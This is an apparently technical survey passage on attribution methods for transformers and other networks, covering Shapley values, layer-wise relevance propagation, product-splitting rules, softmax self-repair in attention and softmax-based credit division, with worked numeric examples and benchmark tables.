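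Consider credit rules that meet two requirements. The first is completeness, or efficiency. The second is called linearity but is much weaker than Shapley's axiom. It applies only to models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and requires each feature's credit to depend only on its own function. Even when a rule meets both requirements, its credits for one input may not show how the model behaves nearby, for example whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, no test of this behavior based on the credits alone can guarantee better results than random guessing.

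In a model with one feature, completeness fixes that feature's credit as the output at the given input minus the output at the baseline. These two inputs may be far apart, and the credit does not determine whether the output is rising or falling at either one.

The theorem also covers proportional rules, because they give the same credits as the Shapley value when a model has no interactions to divide. Other methods can still support inference about the model. The gradient gives the local slope directly, and someone who can query the model repeatedly can change the feature and observe the output. The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee and does not show that credits mislead on typical models.

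Shapley credits for causes that are only on or off lose information in a similar way. Two such causes get credits of 1/2 each in an AND game, in an OR game and when each independently adds 1/2, so the credits don't show how much removing one cause would lower the outcome.

### What a uniqueness theorem can justify

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one rule satisfies a given set of axioms, so anyone who prefers another rule can find out which axiom they must give up. But the theorem gives no reason to accept the axioms, and the Shapley value is not the only rule with such a theorem. *The proportional Shapley value and applications* (Béal, Rémila and colleagues, 2018) characterises both the proportional rule and the Shapley value with comparable sets of axioms, using weaker versions of linearity and of another classical axiom that the proportional rule violates. Lee and colleagues prove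 uniqueness for their priority-aware rule, but two of their axioms exist to make the rule agree with older rules in special cases.

Whether each axiom is justified therefore depends on how the credits will be used. Linearity is useful for averaging over prompts or combining batches. Efficiency is necessary for dividing a fixed total, such as a payment to data providers, but not for choosing which component to inspect first. Symmetry is reasonable when the value function contains everything relevant, but questionable when one training example is known to be a copy of another. The null player axiom is the hardest to dispute, although the correlated-variable example shows that a cause can be null under one value function but not another.

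## Dividing a product between the numbers multiplied inside a transformer

When a layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, the inputs don't interact and the main splitting rules agree. Interactions arise when a transformer multiplies two numbers that both depend on the prompt. This happens in three places:

- An attention head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight.
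- The attention weight depends on a score. To compute the score, the head takes a query vector from the position it is updating and a key vector from a position it might draw on, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products.
- Many recent models have gated MLP layers, which compute two numbers for each neuron, a gate and a signal, and multiply them.

Many interpretability methods trace credit backward from the output to the prompt, and they need a rule for dividing that credit at each product. In an attention head, which multiplies value vectors by attention weights, credit for a value vector goes back to the components that supplied the information, and credit for an attention weight goes back to those that determined which position the head drew on.

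### One product under four rules

Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, giving 4. If absence means replacing a number with 0, the product is an AND game and the interaction term is the entire 4. Researchers have used at least four rules to divide it:

| Rule | Credit of the weight (0.8) | Credit of the value (5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Signal-takes-all | 0 | 4 | 4 |
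| Shares by magnitude | 0.55 | 3.45 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The half rule gives the Shapley value of this game. Signal-takes-all treats one factor, here the attention weight, as a constant and gives all the credit to the other. Gradient times input multiplies each factor by the slope of the output with respect to it. The slope with respect to the weight is 5, so the weight gets 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the value likewise gets 5 × 0.8 = 4. For a product of two numbers, this matches leave-one-out with a baseline of zero, so it counts the joint effect twice.

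Shares by magnitude come from Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023), in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*. Their network has a gate and a signal, and they objected that signal-takes-all ignores the gate even though the gate and the signal both determine the result. To compare the rules, they inverted the scan values in the brain regions with the most credit. When these regions covered the top 40% of credited points, their rule led to the largest drop in the classifier's performance. The evidence is weak because only 40 of the 166 patients had severe disability, which the network was meant to detect.

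The rule also depends on the scale of the two factors. In Lu and colleagues' network, neither the gate nor the signal can exceed 1 in size, so it makes some sense to compare them. Queries and keys have no common scale. Multiplying every query in a head by 10 and dividing every key by 10 would leave the model's outputs unchanged. A query entry of 0.8 and a key entry of 5 would become 8 and 0.5. Their product would still be 4, but the query's share would rise from 0.55 to 3.76 and the key's would fall from 3.45 to 0.24. The other three rules would give the same credits as before.

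### How the baseline changes the amount to divide

Activation patching compares a prompt with a second prompt rather than with zero. Suppose that on the second prompt the weight is 0.5 and the value is 2, so the product is 1 and the change to explain is 4 − 1 = 3. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, write such a change as two solo effects and an interaction. With a₀ and b₀ as the baseline numbers and Δ as the change from them:

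ab − a₀b₀ = b₀·Δa + a₀·Δb + Δa·Δb

3 = 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.9

Only the division of the 0.9 between the weight and the value is open to dispute. The Shapley value assigns half to each, so the weight gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and the value gets 1.5 + 0.45 = 1.95.

| Baseline | Change | Interaction | Shapley credit of weight, value | Possible credit of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
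| 0 × 0 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.5 × 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.05, 1.95 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 × 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5, 0 | 3.5 |

The last column gives the range for rules in the Harsanyi set, which divide only the interaction. With a zero baseline, such a rule can give the weight anything from none of the credit to all of it. The other two baselines determine most or all of the split before a rule is chosen. In the last row, the two prompts differ only in how strongly the head attends to this position, so the weight gets all the credit.

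Signal-takes-all fails in that case. It holds the weight fixed at 0.8, so the value gets 0.8 × (5 − 5) = 0, and the entire change of 3.5 goes unexplained. With the baseline of 0.5 × 2, the value gets 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4, which leaves out the 0.6 that comes from changing the weight alone. The credit adds up to the total change only when the baseline value is zero or the weight is the same on both prompts.

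### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015, when researchers used it to explain image classifiers. It calls credit "relevance" and passes it backward through the network one layer at a time:

1. The starting relevance is the logit of the predicted token, or the difference between two logits.
2. At a linear layer, each input gets a share of a neuron's relevance in proportion to its contribution to that neuron. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 12 and −4. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when the contributions nearly cancel.
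3. An activation function, which transforms a single number, passes all its relevance to that number.
4. A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its size. LRP treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear.
5. At a product of two computed numbers, LRP needs one of the rules above.

The relevance in each layer adds up to the starting amount, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb. Two versions for transformers differ mainly in the last step. CP-LRP, which Ali and co-workers introduced in 2022, uses the signal-takes-all rule, which gives all the relevance of a head's output to the value vectors and none to the attention weights, queries or keys. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and co-workers introduced in 2024, uses the half rule, which gives half to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax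 to the scores, where the half rule splits what arrives between the query and the key. The value would end up with a half and the query and key with a quarter each if the softmax step preserved the total, but it generally doesn't.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that both versions are modified forms of gradient times input. To apply the half rule, one rewrites a product as the sum of two halves and has the software treat one half as a constant. The output stays the same, but the gradient is halved, so each factor gets half the relevance instead of all of it. For CP-LRP, one treats the attention weights as constants.

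### Products of three numbers

Halving at each step is not the same as dividing equally among all the factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show this. A network can multiply the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first:

| Method | Credit of 2 | Credit of 3 | Credit of 4 |
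|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule on (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule on 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The half rule gives the most credit to whichever number is multiplied last. To test this in a trained network, You et al. built two versions of a small image classifier that used attention without a softmax. The versions had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value in different orders. The AttnLRP credits for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical credits for both.

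In an ordinary transformer, the softmax prevents anyone from reordering the multiplications, so this ambiguity doesn't arise in the same form. But the value vector still gets the larger share because the head multiplies by it last. The three-way Shapley value doesn't depend on the order of multiplication. Kakati and Puhan prove that it equals the average of the half rule over all three ways of grouping the factors.

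### RelP and the gates of an MLP

Relevance patching (RelP) combines both product rules. It holds the attention weights fixed, so the values get all the credit in attention, and it uses the half rule for the gates of MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In this model a neuron's activation is h = SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are both weighted sums of the same inputs. SiLU(g) is g multiplied by a number s between 0 and 1 that depends on g. RelP treats s as a constant, which leaves h = s·g·u. If g = Σ Gᵢxᵢ and u = Σ Uᵢxᵢ, gradient times input gives a total of

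Σ xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ = s·u·Σ Gᵢxᵢ + s·g·Σ Uᵢxᵢ = 2·s·g·u = 2h

Every input gets credit through both the gate and the signal, and the credit through each route adds up to h, so the total is 2h. Halving the slope brings the total back to h, as completeness requires. Without this correction, credit would double at every gate it passed through. After ten gates, it would be 1,024 times too large relative to credit that bypassed them, which would distort the ranking of components as well as the total.

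This argument justifies removing the factor of 2, but it doesn't justify dividing the product equally. If RelP treated the whole gate s·g as a constant, as it treats attention weights, the total credit would be s·g·Σ Uᵢxᵢ = h, so that rule would be just as complete. An input that affects only the gate would then get no credit instead of half.

The argument also assumes a baseline of zero. In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues multiply the slope by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. Suppose a gate changes from 0.5 to 0.8 and the signal it multiplies changes from 2 to 5. The gate's credit is then ½ × 5 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the signal's is ½ × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2. These add up to 1.95, although the product changed by 3, from 1 to 4.

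RelP nevertheless performed well. Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates in which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. They ranked neurons by credit, kept the activations of the top ones, replaced the rest with averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP preserved nearly all of it. Integrated gradients did worse in almost every setting, even though it needed ten backward passes through the model and RelP needed one.

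The two methods also treat attention and normalisation differently, so the half rule may not be responsible. The choice of component had a larger effect than the choice of method. Using neurons before the MLP's final matrix, instead of the matrix's outputs, made the selected sets about 100 times smaller.

### Tests that compare fixed attention with the half rule

Arras and colleagues compared the two versions of LRP on about 29,000 natural sentences. They took the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms, divided it among the earlier words, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which fixes the attention weights as CP-LRP does but doesn't trace credit back through MLP layers.

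| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | not tested | 69% | 78% |
| BERT large | not tested | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-2 small | 87% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 75% | 89% |

Fixed attention did better on GPT-2, and the half rule did better on BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Gated MLPs can't fully explain it, because Llama has them but BERT doesn't. The test also assumes that a model uses the subject to pick the verb, so a method that correctly showed a model relying on some other word would score lower.

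You et al. instead judged the methods by their agreement with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records how the model's output changes. They trained BERT to classify film reviews from SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains longer reviews, and computed the correlation between these changes and each method's credits. They also removed tokens in order of credit, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

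| | Leave-one-out | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: correlation with leave-one-out | 1 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SST: gap between removal orders | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IMDB: gap between removal orders | 3.14 | 6.75 | 6.36 |

On SST, LRP with fixed attention agrees with leave-one-out far better than LRP with the half rule does, but the half rule gives a slightly better removal order. On IMDB, the rankings from both versions of LRP beat the leave-one-out ranking by a factor of two, probably because long reviews repeat their verdict and leave-one-out undervalues redundant words. Closer agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't always mean a better ranking.

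When You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP to fixed attention, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers. They attribute much of the difference to how AttnLRP passes credit through the softmax, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving each factor half the credit for the product.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that, for an image model, the score for locating the relevant object was 0.711 when attention was treated as constant and 0.624 when the full gradient passed through the attention block. This also favours treating attention as constant, but the paper compared that with the full gradient rather than the half rule.

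### Different maps with the same total

Kakati and Puhan studied VMamba, an image classifier that isn't a transformer but whose internal memory depends on a product of three computed numbers. They tried several rules for dividing credit for this product among the three numbers on 1,000 images, kept everything else the same, and compared the resulting maps of pixel credit. They also changed the baseline image while keeping the rule the same.

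| What changed | Rank correlation with the original map | Overlap of the top-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule applied in two steps instead of three-way Shapley | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| One fixed order of adding the factors instead of three-way Shapley | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Baseline changed from average colour to white | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Baseline changed from average colour to black | 0.11 | 0.28 |

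The credits in every row add up to the full difference from the baseline, so checking for completeness can't show which map is right. Credits based only on solo effects failed even this test, adding up to about −1% of the total.

The baseline mattered much more than the rule, even though the average difference to explain was nearly the same for the average-colour, white and black images (8.94, 8.98 and 8.93). The comparison is somewhat uneven because the rule changed at only one kind of product, whereas changing the baseline altered numbers throughout the network.

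Kakati and Puhan then tested whether the credits predict the results of interventions. They reset one mechanism at a time to its baseline state and compared the change in the logit with that mechanism's credit. The rank correlation was 0.24 for the entire branch that contains the memory and −0.11 for the memory within a single block. With random noise as the baseline, memory got 30% of the total credit on average, but resetting it throughout the network strengthened the model's prediction, raising the logit by an average of 29% of the total.

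### Queries, keys and values as three causes

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the query, key and value of each attention head as three causes and computes their Shapley values directly. It uses an original prompt and a second prompt with a different correct answer. Each cause counts as present if it comes from the original prompt and absent if it comes from the second, which gives eight combinations per head. The effect being divided is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers. Because the method runs the head for every combination, it needs no separate rule for passing credit through the softmax.

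One task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified which heads in GPT-2 small perform this task. The query got most of the credit in the heads that copy the missing name to the output, and the key got most of it in the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name. If attention were treated as fixed, the value would get all the credit in both groups, and earlier components that affect these heads only through the query or key would get no credit through them.

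Saurez and colleagues used Shapley values to weight the connections between components. The circuits they found came close to those from gradient-based methods. In GPT-2 small, their circuit's distance from the full model's behaviour on the name task was 0.06, against 0.03 for two such methods. But they didn't try other weights, so we can't tell from this result whether equal division helped. Their calculation also covers only the final token position and ignores normalisation.

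### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic removed the interactions by holding the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant at their values for a given prompt. They also trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. This network's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only about a hundred are active at each token. With the weights and divisors fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

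A plain sum requires no splitting rule, which is why Ameisen and colleagues call attribution in this setting well-defined. But fixing the attention weights is itself a decision about credit. The value function no longer includes attention as a possible cause, so the value path gets all the credit, as it does under signal-takes-all.

They found many prompts for which this makes the graph nearly useless. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word. In simpler models, the reason is that "Aunt" came before it. In another example, the model must pick the year World War II ended from three lettered options. The graph traces its answer, B, to the letter B in the list and leaves out how the model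 recognised 1945 as correct, so it wouldn't help an engineer find and correct a mistaken belief about the date.

### Crediting pairs of features for attention

In a follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the product of query and key. They write the model's internal vector at each of the two positions as a sum of features and multiply out the score. With features q₁ and q₂ on the query side and k₁ and k₂ on the key side, the score is a sum of four terms:

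score = q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂

Here each product also includes the head's fixed weights. The full formula adds a constant and an error term on each side. Kamath and colleagues credit each pair of features without dividing the credit between the two, so they report the interaction terms. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, to identify the heads whose scores need explaining.

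For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to features for the names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on the key side of 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at the option containing 1945. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The features that seem worth monitoring or editing therefore differ from those in the original graph, which pointed only to the letter B.

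*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* has a similar aim. It identifies the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another, using a single run of the model and no replacement network.

Pairs are harder to use than single causes. With a hundred active features at each position, one score has 10,000 pairs, and ranking individual features still requires dividing each pair's credit between its two features. The pairs explain only that score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered another word's score, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such cases by hand.

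## Dividing credit by softmax weights

The scores in an attention head compete because the head computes its weights with a softmax, the formula behind the softmax-weighted rule:

weight of i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ), summed over all positions j

Here s_i is the score of position i and τ is the temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary attention head. Some researchers treat a model's attention weights as shares of credit for the head's output. Others score each cause by a separate method and use a softmax to turn the scores into shares.

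### Attention weights as shares of credit

Suppose an attention head attends to three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. (A real value is a vector, but one number is enough here.) The softmax weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. If we treat the weights as credit, the first two positions get about half each.

Yet removing the first position changes the output by only about 0.003. The softmax now covers only the scores 5 and 0, so the second position's weight rises from 0.498 to 0.993 and makes up for nearly all of the loss. Removing only the second position has the same effect. Removing both leaves the third position with a weight of 1 and a value of 0, so the output falls from 0.997 to 0.

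Removing a position with weight w multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − w), so most of the freed weight goes to the positions that already had the most. When those positions hold similar information, they form nearly an OR game, in which any one of them is enough to produce the output. In this example, the interaction term is −0.990. Leave-one-out gives each of the two positions a credit of 0.003, while the Shapley value gives each 0.498, the same as its attention weight.

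That agreement depends on the two scores being equal. If they are 6 and 4 instead, the credits are:

| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.879 | 0.119 |
| Shapley | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.0003 |
| Add-one-in | 0.998 | 0.982 |

The attention weights correctly describe how much the head took from each position on this run. They are a poor guide to what would happen if the first position were blocked, because the second could supply almost the entire output by itself. If an engineer blocked only the first position to keep the information out, the output would still be 0.982.

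### Gradients that vanish at the softmax

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair. They show that it also defeats methods that trace credit backward by gradients. Let w_k be the attention weights and g_k the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The slope with respect to score j is then

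w_j · Σ w_k · (g_j − g_k), summed over all other positions k

In the first example, g_k is the value at position k. For position 1, the term for position 2 is zero because the two values are equal, and the term for position 3 is tiny because its weight is. The slope with respect to position 1's score is about 0.0017, although the slope with respect to its weight is 1. Nearly all the credit is lost in the step from weight to score, so the components that supplied the query and key get almost none.

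Edin and colleagues leave the model's forward run unchanged but recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2 when they trace credit backward. The weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Position 3 now has enough weight for its different value to matter, and the slope formula gives 0.019 instead of 0.0017.

Multiplying a slope by the score can turn it into credit. The matching intervention sets scores to 0 instead of excluding positions. Setting both high scores to 0 makes all three weights equal and lowers the output by 0.330.

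| Method | Credit of each score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Set one score to 0 at a time | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Slope times score | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Slope at temperature 2 times score | 0.095 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.165 | 0.330 |

The temperature adjustment recovers more than half of the joint effect here. Integrated gradients recovers all of it because it follows the scores up from 0, and most of the change happens while they are low.

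Edin and colleagues' full method also uses the half rule for products and holds normalisation fixed. It scored 2.13 on average on a benchmark's measure of how much of a model's performance the most-credited connections preserve, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. It did about as well as integrated gradients on the benchmark's other measure.

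The temperature seems to explain little of this success. In a separate test, Edin and colleagues removed the most-credited words from yes-or-no questions and measured the change in the output of Llama 3.2 1B. The full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the temperature adjustment, 0.45 without the half rule, and 0.36 without fixed normalisation.

They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. But they point out that the joint effect is the right quantity only if an intervention would change several of the interacting scores. Altering a single score should have almost no effect, as the small slope correctly predicts.

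### Credit for a single attention weight

One can also ask what made a head attend to a particular position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* answers this by applying integrated gradients to one attention weight. It treats each cause as a signal, meaning what one earlier component writes in one direction that the head reads. If signal i adds C_ij to the score of position j, its credit for the weight on position s is

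credit of i = ∫ p_s(t) · [ C_is − Σ C_ij · p_j(t) ] dt, where t runs from 0 to 1 and the sum covers all positions j

Here p(t) is the set of attention weights when every score is multiplied by t. The weights are equal at t = 0 and reach their actual values at t = 1, so the credits add up to the actual weight minus the equal share. The bracket compares what the signal adds to the score of s with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to the scores of all positions. A signal that raises every score by the same amount gets no credit, which is correct because it changes no weight.

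In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, suppose signal X adds 5 to position 1 and signal Y adds 5 to position 2. When the weight on position 1 is divided, X gets a credit of 1.23 and Y gets −1.07. These sum to 0.165, the increase in that weight from one third to 0.498. When the head's output is divided instead, X and Y each get 0.165. The sign of Y's credit depends on which effect is divided, because Y reduces the weight on position 1 but is a substitute for X in producing the output.

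The method then removes signals in order of credit, without recomputing the credits after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, typically 1.5 to 2.5 times the equal share. An earlier version approximated the weight by a linear function of the scores. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the earlier version picked out an average of 205 components in GPT-2 small and 688 in Google's Gemma 2 2B, while the new version picked out 85 and 87. The new version also defines signals more narrowly, so the treatment of the softmax explains only part of the reduction.

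### What a position receives and what it writes

Attention weights also leave out the size of the values. The first token of a prompt is often an attention sink, which receives a large weight but whose value adds very little to the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a head's credit among positions. One uses only the gate, which for a head is the attention weight. The other, output-aligned division, multiplies each position's weight by the component of its value in the direction of the head's output, then divides by the total over all positions.

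Suppose one token has a softmax weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3. Multiplying weight by value, they contribute 0.08 and 0.6 to the output. Dividing credit by softmax weight alone gives the first token 80%, while output-aligned division, which uses these contributions, gives it about 12%.

Chen and colleagues traced credit through all of GPT-2 small with each rule, on 50 prompts of each of three kinds:

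| Prompts | First token's share: gate alone | First token's share: output-aligned | First token ranked top: gate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 9.2% | 6.5% | 4% |
| Factual recall | 22.3% | 13.0% | 18% |
| Completing a name | 28.9% | 18.8% | 32% |

The first token never ranked top under output-aligned division. So on about a third of the name-task prompts, someone who relied on the gate alone would conclude that the most important word was one with almost no relevant content.

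The rest of the ranking can still be wrong when the first token gets a lower share. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tests the ranking more directly by removing tokens. Its weights combine attention with the relative size and direction of the vector each token contributes. They predicted the effect of removal better than raw attention weights did, for every model, dataset and number of removed tokens tested.

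Output-aligned division has the same weakness as other proportional rules when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. Without a floor, the credit ranking did no better than chance on 15 test prompts. However, the floor stops the credits from adding up exactly when cancellation is severe.

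Neither rule describes the effect of removing a token. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, removing the first token gives the other a weight of 1, and the output rises from 0.68 to 3. The first token, a sink, adds little to the output but keeps the other token's contribution down. In practice, other sinks may absorb the freed weight, so sinks can be redundant with one another. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, removing image tokens freed a total attention weight of 0.053, and sinks in the text gained 0.051 of it.

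### How temperature and units change the shares

When a softmax divides separately computed scores, someone has to choose the temperature. In the three-cause example, where A and B share a joint effect of 8 and have solo effects of 2 and 0, their total credits are:

| Temperature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6.98 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 6.04 | 3.96 |

A very low temperature gives the whole joint effect to the cause with the higher score, and a very high one divides it almost equally. The third cause, C, has a credit of 5 and ranks between A and B at every temperature. If C's effect were 7 instead, A would rank first at a temperature of 3.9 and C would rank first at 4.

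Changing the units has the same effect as changing the temperature. If the effects are in percentage points, a temperature of 1 gives A 9.05 points. If an engineer records the same effects as fractions, so that A's solo effect is 0.02, a temperature of 1 gives A 6.04 points. The Shapley value and the proportional rule give A the same credit in either unit.

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) standardises the scores within each response to remove their units before applying the softmax. The resulting shares determine how much each token counts in training. But dividing by the spread of the scores gives each response its own effective temperature. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 in one response give the same shares as scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 in another. The second response gets strongly unequal shares even though its scores hardly differ, and the differences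 may be noise.

Another option is to take the logarithm of each score first. The softmax then divides credit in proportion to the scores raised to the power 1/τ, so their units cancel. *Playing the Network Backward* uses such a rule to pass credit through linear layers. At a temperature of 1, the rule exactly matches a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and higher temperatures make the shares more equal. With scores of 3 and 1, the larger share is 75% at a temperature of 1, the same as under the proportional rule, and 63% at a temperature of 2. But logarithms require positive scores, so this version loses the softmax's main advantage over proportional division.

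Researchers can also choose the temperature by testing different values. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) applies a softmax to gradients and finds that the credits were most faithful to the model at a temperature of about 3. At lower temperatures, a few noisy gradients received most of the credit, and small changes to the input altered the credits much more. At high temperatures, the credits barely distinguished informative features from uninformative ones. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports the same trade-off for the attention weights of GPT-2. At temperatures of 1 and above, the weights were about a hundred times less sensitive to small changes in the scores than at very low temperatures, but they were also less selective. The best temperature of 3 is specific to the scale of the gradients tested, so it can't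 be used to choose a temperature for ablation effects or logits.

### Do the softmax axioms fit causal credit?

Riday and colleagues prove that only the softmax meets a list of requirements for their problem of dividing one person's standing among groups. A group's score is the sum of the person's interaction terms with its other members. In their example, a legislator has scores of 0.90 for the Finance committee, 0.10 for Budget and −0.15 for Rules, and a temperature of 1 gives shares of 56%, 25% and 19%. Five requirements lead to the exponential form:

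- Valid shares: every group gets a positive share, and the shares add up to 1.
- Continuity: a small change in the interactions makes only a small change in the shares.
- Independence of irrelevant groups: the ratio between two groups' shares doesn't depend on which other groups are in the comparison.
- Value sufficiency: one function turns each group's score into its weight before normalisation, and nothing else about the group matters.
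- Decomposability: if a score is the sum of two separate parts, the group's weight before normalisation is the product of the weights for the parts.

Monotonicity, the requirement that a higher score bring a larger share, then makes the temperature positive. A final requirement makes the temperature the same for everyone, though nothing in the list determines its value. Riday and colleagues also list scale invariance, but the softmax satisfies it only if the temperature doubles whenever the scores double.

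Continuity and monotonicity are as reasonable for causes as for committees, but positive shares are harder to justify. A legislator belongs to all three committees, so a positive share for each makes sense. But a component may have no effect or a harmful one, and a softmax over all components would still give it positive credit. Using the softmax only to divide each interaction term among its members avoids crediting a cause with no effect, because such a cause belongs to no interaction.

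Independence of irrelevant groups conflicts with giving redundant causes less credit than necessary ones. Suppose an effect of 1 requires both A and B, so each gets half the credit. Now add C, an exact substitute for B. The Shapley value gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, because A is still necessary and B no longer is. All three solo effects are 0, so dividing the whole effect with a softmax gives each cause a third. This keeps A and B equal, as independence of irrelevant groups requires.

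The proof relies mainly on decomposability, but there is little reason to require it when dividing causal credit. It implies that only the difference between two scores matters. At a temperature of 1, solo effects of 1 and 2 give shares of 27% and 73%, and so do solo effects of 101 and 102, although the causes in the second pair are almost equally strong. Riday and colleagues defend the requirement by analogy with independent pieces of evidence, whose likelihoods multiply, and acknowledge that it is a substantive modelling choice. They describe value sufficiency and the shared temperature as "convention-like".

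The proof also covers only a person who belongs to at least two groups, one of which has at least two other members, including someone who shares no other group with that person. Attention heads and training examples don't come with such memberships. The theorem supports using the softmax to divide standing among known groups, but it gives no independent reason to divide a causal effect that way.

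### Softmax, hard assignment, optimal transport and markets

*Attribution Markets* (Ishbulatov, 2026) compared four rules for crediting logged hours of work to planned tasks, given a noisy score for how well each piece of work matched each task. The true shares were known.

- Hard assignment gives all the hours to the best match, if its score is high enough.
- A softmax divides each piece of work separately.
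- Optimal transport also produces smooth shares, but adjusts them together so that no task's total goes far beyond its planned hours.
- In the market, tasks use their planned hours to bid for pieces of work. Each gets a share equal to its fraction of the price, which includes a small reserve bid that leaves some work uncredited.

Ishbulatov generated 15 artificial datasets, each with seven tasks and about 170 pieces of work, and tested the rules at three levels of noise. Error is the average fraction of a piece of work that went to the wrong place. False credit is the number of hours credited to tasks that were not involved.

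| Rule | Error: no noise | Error: medium noise | Error: high noise | False credit, no noise (hours) | Worst excess over plan, high noise (hours) | Shares of exactly 0, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assignment | 0.331 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 7.7 | 5.90 | 91% |
| Softmax | 0.356 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 52.7 | 11.18 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 0.237 | 0.380 | 0.555 | 20.4 | 0.0005 | 0% |
| Market | 0.319 | 0.462 | 0.588 | 25.9 | 0 | 86% |

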